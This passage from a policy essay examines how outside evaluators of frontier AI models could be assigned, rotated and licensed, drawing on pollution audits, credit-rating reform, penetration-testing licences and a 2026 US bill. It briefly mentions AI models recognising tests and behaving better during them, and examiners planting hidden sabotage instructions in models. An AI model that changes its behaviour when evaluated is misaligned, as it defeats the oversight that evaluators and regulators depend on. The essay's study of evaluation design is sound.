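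Repeat measurement was cheap in Gujarat because a second team could sample the same chimney with the same equipment. Benchmark scores are the closest equivalent for a frontier model, since a second evaluator could run the same tasks if the developer kept the same version of the model and gave the same access. An attempt to break a model's safeguards is harder to repeat because much depends on the testers' skill. There is no independent measurement against which to check a judgement about whether AI agents could start a rogue deployment, so a second evaluator could only add another opinion. Paying evaluators for agreement in such cases would reward them for following the majority, which might be wrong.

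Gujarat also had many auditors who could do the same job. In the first year, 42 firms audited factories in the study, and more firms wanted to join the new system than were needed. There are far fewer evaluators of frontier models, and they differ in what they can test.

Setting the fee is another difficulty. The researchers could calculate a fair price from the regulator's standard charges for sampling, but no such price list exists for AI evaluations. An evaluation might involve four days of biology tests or several months inside a company, so a flat fee would overpay some evaluators and lead others to do less work. The assigning body would probably have to set a price for each type of assessment and revise it often.

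Finally, a factory that failed to submit an audit risked closure, but OpenAI can reject staff that Transluce sends, and no law obliges it to admit Transluce. A developer with that power could turn away a randomly assigned evaluator it disliked, so evaluators would need a legal right of access for random assignment to work. The fall in emissions also depended on a regulator that punished the worst offenders. For an honest report on a dangerous model to have a similar effect, an authority, customer or insurer would have to act on it.

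### Anthropic's proposal to rate evaluators

Anthropic proposes assigning evaluators at random in high-stakes cases, but only from among those that agencies have rated highly on criteria set in advance, such as the rigour of their public reasoning. This would avoid giving weak evaluators the same chance as strong ones, as a plain lottery does. In other cases, developers could presumably keep choosing their own evaluators, though a poor rating might make an evaluator less attractive. The framework doesn't define a high-stakes case or a high rating.

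The criterion makes sense because an agency often can't tell whether an evaluator's conclusion is correct, but it can check whether the evaluator gave evidence, considered other explanations and disclosed what the tests didn't cover. An evaluator that declared a model safe after one multiple-choice test would score badly even if the model later caused no harm.

But a well-argued report can rest on poor experiments. The criterion also favours evaluators that are free to publish, and SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish. An agency could reduce both problems by reading the full reports in confidence and paying a second evaluator to repeat a sample of the tests. The agency would still have a lot of influence over evaluators that needed high ratings to get work. If officials wanted reassuring findings, they might come to see reassuring reports as more rigorous. Using several graders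 from outside government would make this less likely.

One of the framework's enforcement options would support random assignment by letting an agency act against a developer if the evaluator had too little time or access for a sound evaluation. Without such a rule, a developer that could not choose its evaluator might give one it did not want only a few days with a restricted version of the model.

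### An example with four developers and five evaluators

Suppose four developers, A to D, each need assessments in biology, hacking and loss of control, which makes 12 jobs. Five evaluators are available, but each has its own specialisms, and most have a conflict of interest with at least one developer. Evaluator 5, for example, might be a consultancy that sells products made by A and D.

| Evaluator | Fields | Conflict of interest with |
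|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biology | B |
| 2 | Hacking | None |
| 3 | Loss of control | A |
| 4 | Hacking, loss of control | C |
| 5 | Biology, hacking | A and D |

If any evaluator could do any job, each draw would have five candidates. The next table shows who is left for each job.

| Developer | Biology | Hacking | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2, 4 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 2, 4, 5 | 3, 4 |
| C | 1, 5 | 2, 5 | 3 |
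| D | 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 4 |

The 12 jobs have 60 possible pairings of job and evaluator. Specialisms reduce these to 28, and conflicts reduce them to 20. Five of the jobs have only one evaluator left, so no draw is needed for them. Evaluator 1 is the only candidate for biology at both A and D. If A and D finished new models in the same week, one of them might have to wait.

A minimum rating would further reduce the number of candidates in the draw. If evaluator 4 fell below the standard, nobody could assess loss of control at A, eight jobs would have one candidate each, and only three would have more than one.

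Outside assignment has some value even when only one evaluator is eligible, because the developer can't replace that evaluator with a more lenient one. But the developer then knows well in advance who will assess it, so it has time to cultivate the relationship. The assigning body could enlarge the pool by accepting minor conflicts if evaluators disclosed them. For example, it might allow a small contract that ended years ago, but not a current one.

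New evaluators would help most in the fields with the fewest candidates. One new biology evaluator without conflicts would give three more jobs a second candidate, making a real draw possible. Every hacking job already has at least two candidates, so a new hacking evaluator would not add any draws.

### The Franken amendment

The United States came close to assigning credit rating agencies in this way after the 2008 financial crisis. In May 2010 the Senate passed an amendment by Al Franken, a Democrat, on structured finance products (securities backed by pools of mortgages or other loans). HousingWire reported that issuers would submit each new security to a board under the SEC, and the board would assign a rating agency at random. The board would decide which agencies qualified and review them every year, partly on how accurate their ratings had been. An issuer could buy extra ratings from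 agencies of its choice, but only after obtaining the assigned one.

The case for assignment was strongest for structured finance securities. Brookings' *Credit rating agency reform is incomplete* explains that a few firms issued most of them, so an agency that lost one client lost a lot of income. The securities were also complex, which made inflated ratings hard to spot. Ordinary corporate bonds had many issuers, and Brookings didn't think they had the same problem. Frontier AI resembles structured finance in both respects, because there are only a handful of developers and outsiders find their products hard to judge.

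The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, replaced the amendment with a study. Under the US Code's *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings* (2014), the SEC had to report to Congress within two years and then set up an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", using the Senate's design unless it found a better one. Brookings reads this as requiring the SEC to create the board if it recommended no other business model. But the quoted phrase gave the SEC considerable room to decide that no system was necessary.

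In its 2011 request for comments, the SEC raised several practical problems with having a board assign work to rating agencies. Agencies would no longer have to compete on price, so somebody would have to set their fees. Fees that were too high would burden issuers, and fees that were too low might lead agencies to do less careful work or decline to take part. The SEC also asked whether assignment would delay new securities, whether the board could hire enough experts, and whether investors would treat an assigned rating as a government "stamp of approval" and do less of their own checking.

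The market was also concentrated. Eight agencies were registered to rate these securities, and the largest three had produced about 94% of the outstanding ratings, according to estimates in the Federal Register notice. An equal draw would have given five-eighths of the work to the other five agencies, which had produced only about 6% of the ratings. The board could have weighted the draw by each agency's capacity, but most of the work would then have gone to the largest three.

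HuffPost's *Nothing Should Be Random About Rating Agency Assignments* objected that the approved agencies' qualifications varied too much for a random draw. Its author's firm, Allonhill, reviewed loan data for rating agencies and so had a business interest in how the system worked. *The SEC's Credit Ratings Roundtable* (2013), from SIFMA, a securities industry trade association, argued that every way of paying for ratings, including assignment, has its own conflicts and distortions. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that the conflicts are equally serious.

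SEC staff published the study, *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012), in December 2012, about five months late. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, they compared an assignment system with two alternatives. One was to change an existing SEC programme that encouraged agencies to rate securities without being hired to do so. The other was to find a different way of paying agencies that would reward accuracy. The staff recommended only that the SEC hold a roundtable. Its title page states that the Commission had expressed no view on the study's findings.

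The roundtable took place on 14 May 2013, and its agenda again included questions about unintended consequences and constitutional problems. About three years later, Brookings reported that the SEC had taken no further action, endorsed no business model and given no explanation. Brookings suggested that the difficulty of choosing a business model might partly explain the delay. The law probably contributed too, because it set a deadline for the study but none for the assignment system. A legislature that wants random assignment of AI evaluators would do better to put the system and its starting date in the law than to ask an agency to consider it.

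### Compulsory rotation

Rotation limits how long an evaluator can work with the same developer. It should make the evaluator less dependent on that client and bring in a successor who may notice problems the first one missed. The successor also has little reason to defend the first evaluator's mistakes.

The main drawback of rotating evaluators is lost knowledge. In *Auditor tenure and rotation*, Lennox explains that American law requires the lead partner on a company's financial audit, and the partner who reviews the work, to rotate at least every five years, but lets the company keep the same audit firm. A 2003 federal study concluded that making companies rotate audit firms might not be the most efficient way to improve audits, given the cost of changing auditors and the knowledge that would be lost.

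Later evidence is more favourable to changing audit firms, though still mixed. *Mandatory Audit Rotation*, an international study, found that companies manipulated their reported earnings less and recognised losses sooner after countries adopted rotation rules. But it also found lower audit quality in the years immediately before and after a change of auditor. *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) described the earlier research as inconclusive but found support for the European Union's requirement to rotate audit firms.

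The poor results just before a change are a little surprising. An auditor in its final year can't keep the client by pleasing it, so *q* in the earlier inequality falls almost to zero. Perhaps auditors make less effort for a client they are about to lose. If so, rotation may make evaluators more willing to report problems but less likely to find them.

The loss of knowledge when evaluators change could be especially serious for frontier models. A new evaluator would have to learn the developer's internal tools, how it trained its models, and what earlier assessments left unresolved, and the developer might release several models in that time. The outgoing evaluator could work alongside its successor for a few months and hand over its tests and open questions, but the developer would have to allow them to share confidential information. Rotating only the lead researchers would preserve more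 knowledge, as it does in American auditing, but the organisation would still have a reason to keep the developer as a client.

Rotation also does little to prevent evaluator shopping if the developer chooses each successor. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when auditors were falsely reporting 29% of readings as compliant. A better design might assign an evaluator at random for a fixed term and forbid an immediate second term. Duflo and colleagues suggest that terms longer than a year may suit complex work where the auditor needs time to learn about the client. This design still requires at least two suitable evaluators for each job. In the example above, developer B could not rotate its biology evaluator because evaluator 5 is the only candidate.

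## What an evaluator would have to show to qualify

Random assignment and compulsory rotation both need a list of qualified evaluators, so somebody has to decide who belongs on it. The list will include evaluators that miss dangers if the standard is too low, and some jobs will have no candidates if it is too high.

### From a published standard to a licence

The table runs from the least strict form of qualification to the strictest.

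| Form | Who checks | What they check | What an organisation without it may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published standard | Usually the evaluator itself | Whether an evaluation followed the standard | Any work |
| Registration | A public office | Whether the evaluator disclosed the required facts | Any work, unless a law reserves some for registered evaluators |
| Accreditation | A recognised accreditation body | Competence and procedures, against a published standard | Any work, unless a customer or a law insists on accreditation |
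| Licence | A public authority | Whatever the law requires, usually competence, independence and good conduct | Any work except the job reserved for licence holders |

In practice, accreditation and licensing overlap. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Garcia and Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum benchmarks and assign them to audits, using money from developers that opted in. Unaccredited auditors could still find clients elsewhere, but not through the clearinghouse. If most developers joined, accreditation would have much the same effect as a licence.

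In July 2026 the European AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. A regulator could then give less weight to a report from a low-scoring evaluator without excluding it. But if a law requires a "qualified" evaluator, someone still has to set a minimum score.

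Under a narrow licensing rule, a developer has to get its legally required assessment from a licence holder, but a university can still test the same model and publish its findings. Similarly, in financial auditing, only an approved firm can sign off a listed company's accounts, but any analyst may criticise them. A broad licensing rule would forbid anyone without a licence from testing models for other people. That would stop some careless work, but it would also silence outsiders who find problems that the official evaluators missed.

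The authority can license organisations, individuals or both. An organisation's licence can cover things that no individual controls, such as its funding and computer security. But a small evaluator whose skill in biology depends on two people could keep its licence after both had left. An individual's licence moves with the person, which would help experts who want to start a new evaluator. American auditing combines the two. States license individual accountants, and their firms must register with the PCAOB to audit listed companies.

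### Existing standards

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, most closely fits the work of frontier model evaluators. Bak-Coleman counts twelve member organisations in the forum, and METR, SecureBio and Transluce were among the first to use the standard. SecureBio, which helped write it, describes its five parts: enough access and resources, few conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods and results, and protection of sensitive information.

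These parts describe the conditions of an evaluation more than the evaluator's ability. An organisation with plenty of time, no conflicts of interest and poor technical skills might meet most of them. An authority that wanted to use AEF-1 for licensing would therefore have to add a test of competence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of publicly documented evaluation projects, notes that AEF-1 fits some of them imperfectly because it is meant for outside evaluations of developers' systems.

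NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI bodies whose ten members include the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, published a best-practice document for outside evaluators in July. Evaluators can learn from it, but it is not binding.

Accreditation bodies in many other trades use standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). One of these, ISO/IEC 17025, requires a testing laboratory to show that it is impartial, that its staff are competent, that its methods are valid and that it knows how uncertain its measurements are. Accreditation applies to named tests, so an evaluator could in principle obtain it for running a particular benchmark. It would be much harder to obtain for an open-ended attempt to break a model's safeguards, because there is no agreed method to validate.

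ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies, such as those that examine lifts, which rely more on professional judgement than laboratories do. Its strictest category of independence excludes organisations that design, make or sell the things they inspect. This standard would suit a review of a developer's risk report better than the laboratory standard would. But evaluators agree far less about what makes a frontier model safe than lift inspectors do about lifts.

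ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers auditors who certify a company's AI management system against another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. An AI management system is the company's policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI. An auditor could find all of these in order without testing a model, so ISO/IEC 42006 does not cover testing for the dangerous abilities that evaluators of frontier models look for.

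The British government has started with individuals, publishing a roadmap in September 2025 for an AI assurance profession whose members would check AI systems of every kind. It planned to begin with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, which could later support certification or registration. These plans could eventually produce more people able to test frontier models, but they do not set a standard for such tests.

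### Technical competence

Competence is especially important in tests of dangerous abilities because an unskilled evaluator tends to get a reassuring result. A model's abilities depend partly on its "harness" (the tools, memory and computing budget around it), as OpenAI argued in a guide to outside evaluations summarised in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. An evaluator that builds a poor harness may see a model fail at a hacking task that a skilled attacker could get it to complete. The evaluator would then report in good faith that the model is safe.

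Credentials are easiest to check, but they guarantee little about an evaluator's work. Gujarat's pollution auditors needed relevant degrees, and many of their readings were still false, though mostly because of dishonesty. Few people have a formal qualification in evaluating frontier models anyway.

An authority could read an applicant's past reports instead. The reports would reveal more about the applicant's skill, but relying on them would favour evaluators that developers had already given access. Past work in one field is also weak evidence of skill in another. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes three uses for outside assessments: confirming a developer's claims, adding an independent method and supplying expertise. An organisation that is good at confirming claims might have no expertise in virology.

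Evaluators need even broader expertise if a law covers more than catastrophic risks. Guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, list privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety among the subjects evaluators may need to understand, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A licence should therefore name the fields it covers, as accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 does.

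The most direct check is a trial. The authority would take a model, plant some problems in it, such as a hidden instruction to sabotage certain code, and see how many the applicant finds. Suppose it plants ten problems and requires the applicant to find seven. If an evaluator has an independent chance *p* of finding each problem, its chance of passing is

Σ C(10, *k*) × *p*<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>10 − *k*</sup>, summed from *k* = 7 to 10

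where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* problems out of ten.

A good evaluator that finds 80% of problems would pass 88% of the time. A weak one that finds half of them would pass 17% of the time. If it could take three separate trials, it would have a 43% chance of passing at least once. A trial with 40 problems and a pass mark of 28 would be much better, because the good evaluator would fail only about 4% of the time and the weak one would pass less than 1% of the time. But someone has to design 40 realistic problems and replace them once applicants have seen them.

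A trial also tests only for problems that the examiners know how to plant, which is the main weakness of any competence test in a field whose methods are unsettled. NIST chose not to prescribe particular methods in its outline of a proposed standard for testing AI because they are changing so quickly. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that broader tests add more sources of variation.

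Models can also recognise tests and behave better during them. An evaluator might pass an exam written last year using a method that newer models recognise as a test, while an applicant with a better but unfamiliar method fails. An authority can reduce this risk by updating its exams often and letting applicants defend their own methods before outside experts. It cannot remove the risk, so a licence in this field will be weaker evidence of competence than a pilot's licence.

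### Financial independence

An evaluator could be required to show from its accounts that no single developer provides more than a set share of its income. The international code of ethics for accountants requires safeguards when a client such as a listed company provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running. If an authority made 15% a hard cap on income from any one developer, an evaluator funded entirely by developers' fees would need at least seven developers as clients. There are hardly that many frontier developers, so specialist evaluators would need grants or other work, while a large consultancy would pass easily.

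A cap on fees would also not cover ties through jobs and investments. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several such gaps in AEF-1. One question on the AEF-1 checklist is whether evaluation staff *currently* work for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator could answer "no" even if a staff member had resigned from the developer a month earlier or had a job offer from it.

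This happened in METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which recorded "no" although one of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks, which is how Bak-Coleman learned of them. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which may well cover such talks. But a less scrupulous evaluator could answer the specific question truthfully and disclose nothing more.

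The scientific journal *PNAS* uses a longer period, treating competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before an article's submission. AI licensing rules could require evaluators to disclose ties from the previous four years without banning everyone who had worked for a developer in that time, because a ban would exclude many of the best-qualified people. When American heart specialists write treatment guidelines, a panel member with ties to an affected company can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations concerned. Similarly, a former OpenAI researcher could explain how OpenAI trains its models but leave the verdict to colleagues.

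Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 bars a developer from controlling the evaluator that assesses it, but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. No public evidence shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire. But a rival may benefit from a harsh report, so the independence test should cover investors with an interest in either a favorable or a harsh result.

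An authority can't apply any of these tests without seeing the evaluator's contracts. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* had to rely on public documents, and anything those documents didn't mention might not exist or might just be unreported. The right thresholds are also unsettled, and participants at the European workshop asked for clearer criteria for scoring financial and managerial independence.

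### Security and records

Security is probably the easiest criterion to test, because other industries already have methods for it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists controls a developer might require, including vetted staff, company-managed devices, activity logs, and "least-privilege" access, which gives each person only what the task requires. An authority could inspect these controls and hire someone to try to break into the evaluator's systems.

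Deciding how much security to require is difficult. A group that asks a public chatbot questions about school safety needs little, but an evaluator with access to an unreleased model's internals could be a target for foreign intelligence services. If every applicant had to protect itself against those services, small groups would pay for security they did not need. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also warns that security controls must still allow evaluators to do a thorough, independent assessment.

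Good records let someone else check the work. SecureBio keeps some of its test questions entirely private and compares models' scores on these with their scores on questions it has shared. A model that does much better on the shared questions may have seen them in training. SecureBio also puts unique strings of text into its tests so it can detect leaks onto the internet, and it publishes corrections when it finds errors.

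An authority could ask for the complete records of a past evaluation and have another team repeat part of it. Caroline Siegel Singh similarly suggested to Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators share their results so that others can judge the quality. These checks would catch scoring errors and missing tests, but even a perfectly documented evaluation can measure the wrong thing. The AI Security Institute's open questions for evaluators include which measures to prioritise and how flexible a report template should be. Reports that follow a rigid template are easier to inspect, but the template may discourage evaluators from looking beyond it.

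### Freedom to publish

METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows how hard it is to judge an evaluator's freedom to publish. METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could report this finding, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had complete independence to reach its conclusions, but accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster.

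An authority could read the contract to see who decides on redactions and whether the developer can block a report. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would allow redactions only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety, and would put a time limit on the process. The authority could also compare the full and published versions of a sample of reports to see whether the redactions changed the meaning.

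An evaluator's freedom to publish also depends on the developer. SecureBio's principles give developers no power to redact unfavourable results, but SecureBio still needs Anthropic's permission to publish its work with the company. If a licence required full freedom to publish, a developer could disqualify an evaluator by refusing permission. A legislature could avoid this by requiring developers to accept standard publication terms from every licensed evaluator. Licensing could then depend on whether the evaluator had used that freedom properly.

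### One applicant under Fathom's model

Fathom has proposed the best-known licensing model. The government would set safety outcomes and license expert groups, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to verify that AI systems achieve them. Verification would be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. Developers would volunteer to gain customers' trust, clearer legal protection and access to insurance.

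Fathom divides up the work but does not set out a procedure for applying for a licence or losing one. The following example keeps that division of roles and bases the procedure on those of other licensed trades. The applicant is an invented non-profit with 25 staff that tests models' hacking abilities.

The government first sets an outcome, for example that a model must not enable an untrained person to shut down a power grid. The applicant then submits a plan for verifying this with its own tools. It also submits its accounts, contracts, security arrangements and the names of its senior staff. Fathom wants IVOs to examine the models directly, so a plan that only checks the developer's paperwork would not be enough.

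The agency then inspects the applicant's security, interviews its staff and sets a trial with planted weaknesses. The applicant does well, but its only expert on power stations worked for one of the developers until last year. The agency grants a three-year licence for hacking tests, on condition that the expert does not judge that developer's models and that the applicant reports any new conflict of interest within 30 days.

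Over the next three years, the agency repeats a sample of the applicant's tests and investigates complaints. At renewal, it should examine the applicant again with current models and methods, because the original trial will be out of date. If the power-station expert has left and not been replaced, the agency could remove that field from the licence and renew the rest.

The hardest decision would be whether to revoke a license. Suppose a model that an evaluator verified helps someone attack a power grid. The evaluator may have been careless, or it may have run every reasonable test and still missed the problem. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, about a workshop held in Paris in February 2026, describes one reason why even careful evaluators would often miss problems. Typical evaluations use a handful of prompts, while some failures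 appear only after hundreds of exchanges. Participants also noted that evaluators tend to test for harms they already know how to measure.

The agency would need to judge the applicant's conduct by what a competent evaluator could have known at the time. It would also have to decide what happens to every other model the applicant had verified. If the developers of those models lost their legal protection immediately, they would lobby against revocation, and the agency might hesitate to act. A short grace period in which another IVO repeated the work would reduce this pressure, if one was available.

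The workshop included a tabletop simulation of how regulators, developers and verifiers would interact and what would happen when something went wrong. Its panellists also said that industry demand for independent verification was still weak and that investors hesitated to invest in a market whose potential to grow was unproven. Our applicant might therefore pay for a licence and find few voluntary customers.

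Fathom expects competition between IVOs to improve their tests. That may happen if customers and insurers can recognise good work, but when developers choose and pay the IVO, competition can also reward leniency. Fathom accepts that a competitive market fits voluntary verification more naturally than compulsory verification.

### How penetration testers qualify

Evaluators resemble penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their computer systems and report the weaknesses. Both need deep access to a client's secrets, and the client may struggle to tell a thorough test that found nothing from a superficial one.

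Since April 2022, Singapore's Cybersecurity Act has required a licence for anyone in the business of providing penetration tests to others, including foreign companies that sell to the Singaporean market. At first, a two-year licence cost a business S$1,000 and an individual provider S$500. Working without one can bring a fine of up to S$50,000, up to two years in prison, or both. A company can test its own systems without a licence.

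Applicants must show that they and their senior managers are "fit and proper", including by disclosing matters such as convictions for dishonesty. Licence holders must also keep records of their work for at least three years. These rules should help to keep out criminals and let the authorities trace what a tester did, but they do much less to show whether the tester is skilled. Singapore earlier considered licensing the individual employees of some providers, but dropped the idea after a public consultation.

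Britain has no general licence for penetration testing. CREST, an industry body, examines individual testers and accredits testing companies after reviewing their procedures. The National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, runs a stricter scheme called CHECK for tests of government systems and other critical networks. A CHECK company needs qualified team leaders and security-cleared staff. A company without either approval may still test for private customers.

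| | Singapore's licence | CREST | CHECK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Government | Industry body | Government |
| Compulsory | Yes, to sell tests | No | Generally, for sensitive public systems |
| Main check | Character and records | Company procedures and individual exams | Individual skills, clearance and company procedures |

In 2020, notes on CREST's exams appeared online, which raised suspicions that some candidates had known what to expect, and CREST opened an investigation. There seems to be no good public evidence in either country on whether licensed or approved testers find more weaknesses than other testers. The schemes do show that governments can check testers' backgrounds cheaply and can reserve sensitive work for approved teams without banning everyone else.

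The exams would be harder to copy. A penetration tester who gets into a system has proved that the weakness exists, and the client can usually reproduce the attack. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, argued at a 2024 workshop that AI evaluations are more complex because models behave probabilistically and the way they cause harm is hard to pin down. Tests of a model's hacking ability are closest to a penetration tester's work, so an authority could begin with a practical exam for those tests. For loss of control, it would have to rely much more on expert judgement of the applicant's methods.

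## Laws and bills that license, register or define evaluators

The most detailed plan for licensing evaluators of frontier models is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It carries over the safety provisions of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June. Several states have chosen milder measures, and the European Union relies on a voluntary code.

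### Which developers need which check

The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold in Anthropic's framework. It groups their developers by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, including the revenue and spending of affiliated companies.

| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Compulsory outside check |
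|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | None |
| Large frontier | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit by a third party, which needs no licence |
| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The yearly audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

The yearly audit checks whether the developer has followed its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks. The IVO judges whether the plan and the way the developer carries it out reduce those risks enough. A developer with a weak plan could pass the audit by following it but should fail the IVO's assessment.

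The bill defines "enough" as the point where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is an odd judgment to ask of a technical evaluator, because a biology specialist can test how much a model would help someone make a weapon but has no special skill in predicting what it will do for medicine or economic growth. An IVO that wanted to please its client could assume large benefits, and that assumption would be hard to disprove.

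A developer falls into a category only if it meets both the revenue and the spending test. A company that had spent $15 billion on AI but sold nothing would therefore need neither check, however capable its models were. It would still have to publish a report when it deployed a model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The official in charge could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

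The third party that does the yearly audit must have shown competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The developer and the auditor must not hold a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment must not depend on the results. These rules resemble two of the three minimum conditions in the researchers' open letter of September. The bill has no clear equivalent of the third condition, which rules out other significant business with a developer. The bill also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the term covers a sales partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic.

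### How an IVO would get its licence

The Commerce Secretary would appoint an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would grant the licences. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the licensing regulations.

An applicant would submit a plan that set out:

- the benchmarks and methods it would use
- how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer had made them
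- how it would keep its methods up to date
- its subcontractors
- the technical qualifications of its staff

The Under Secretary would have to find that every part of the plan was adequate and that the applicant had shown its independence from the AI industry. Expert panels on particular risks could advise on granting and revoking licences. The bill does not require a practical trial, so an applicant might qualify on a well-written plan, but the regulations could add a trial.

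The bill also leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules to the regulations. The regulations would have to require IVOs to report their sources of funding and revenue, and to audit their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. The bill sets no limit on the share of an IVO's income that may come from one developer, and no waiting period for staff who move between IVOs and developers.

The bill does not specify who pays the IVO. Because the developer has to "retain" one, it would presumably choose the IVO and pay its fees. The bill bans payment that depends on results for the yearly audit but not for IVOs, although the regulations could extend the ban to them. If the Under Secretary took "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" literally, it would be hard to license any organisation that depended on developers' fees. A looser reading that covered only ownership and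 staff would leave IVOs with an incentive to please the developers paying them.

Evaluator shopping would therefore be legal among licensed IVOs. The bill contains no ratings, random assignment or compulsory rotation. Its main safeguard against shopping is that the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. An unannounced assessment by a different IVO would resemble the repeat readings in Gujarat, which made false reports easier to expose. But the bill sets no minimum number of extra assessments and does not require a different IVO to do them.

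A subcontracting clause would let an IVO pass part of an assessment to another organisation, but the IVO would remain responsible for the result. The subcontractor would have to meet the same rules on conflicts of interest, confidentiality and qualifications, but apparently would not need its own licence. A small specialist group, such as one with ten biologists, could then work under a larger IVO instead of building every skill that a full assessment requires.

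### From assessment to emergency order

A very large developer would have to give its IVO timely access to staff, systems, unredacted records and anything else the work reasonably required. The assessment would also cover models the developer used only internally. The developer could impose security rules only if they were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

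The IVO would report at least every six months. Each report would start a fixed timetable:

1. The IVO sends the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same moment.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government a response that includes the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

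Sending the report to the developer and the government at the same time is a useful protection, because the developer cannot object to a finding in the final version before the government has seen it. The developer could still press for changes to an earlier draft, since the bill does not forbid the IVO from sharing one.

If the IVO later concluded that a favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to submit a supplementary report. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model's development or use. A first order could last about 45 days, after which the Secretary could issue a renewable 90-day final order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

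Below that level of danger, an IVO would have less power. A developer that withheld access or missed a deadline could be fined up to $1 million a day, but no clause expressly requires it to follow the IVO's recommendations, so the pressure to do so would come mainly from publication of the report.

The developer would control that publication at first. It could redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and several other interests, if it described and justified what it removed. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction, but the bill gives the IVO no right to request a review or to publish anything itself. METR's voluntary agreement with Anthropic is better in this respect, because METR may say publicly that it considers the redactions excessive.

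### Losing a licence, and finding enough IVOs

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence after finding, for example, that its plan was misleading, that it had seriously departed from the plan, that it had lost its independence or that new technology had made its methods obsolete.

Under the strictest ground, an IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified did not meet the standard for catastrophic risk, unless the IVO had identified the problem, recommended adequate corrections and been ignored. The bill makes no exception for an IVO that ran every reasonable test and still missed the danger. This gives IVOs a strong reason to search hard, but it also rewards defensive reports. An IVO that lists every conceivable weakness and recommends a correction for each can later argue that it gave a warning.

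Such a rule would be hard to enforce if there were few IVOs. If the government closed one of only three, some developers might have nobody to assess them. An official who foresaw this might avoid making the finding that triggers revocation.

The bill allows for a shortage of IVOs at the start. The duty to retain an IVO would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with the capacity to take on work. If no applicant qualified, the duty would never begin. However, licensing a single IVO with room for one client would start that one-year period for every very large developer.

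The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity, the barriers facing new ones and their independence from the industry. The first report would be due a year after enactment. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the regulations and licensed an IVO immediately afterwards, developers would have about 18 months from enactment to retain one. The first report would then give Congress about six months' warning of a shortage.

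### What changed after the June draft

The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), put CAISI in charge of licensing, but the July bill doesn't mention CAISI. The July bill also changes who needs an IVO and how the government would pay for supervising it.

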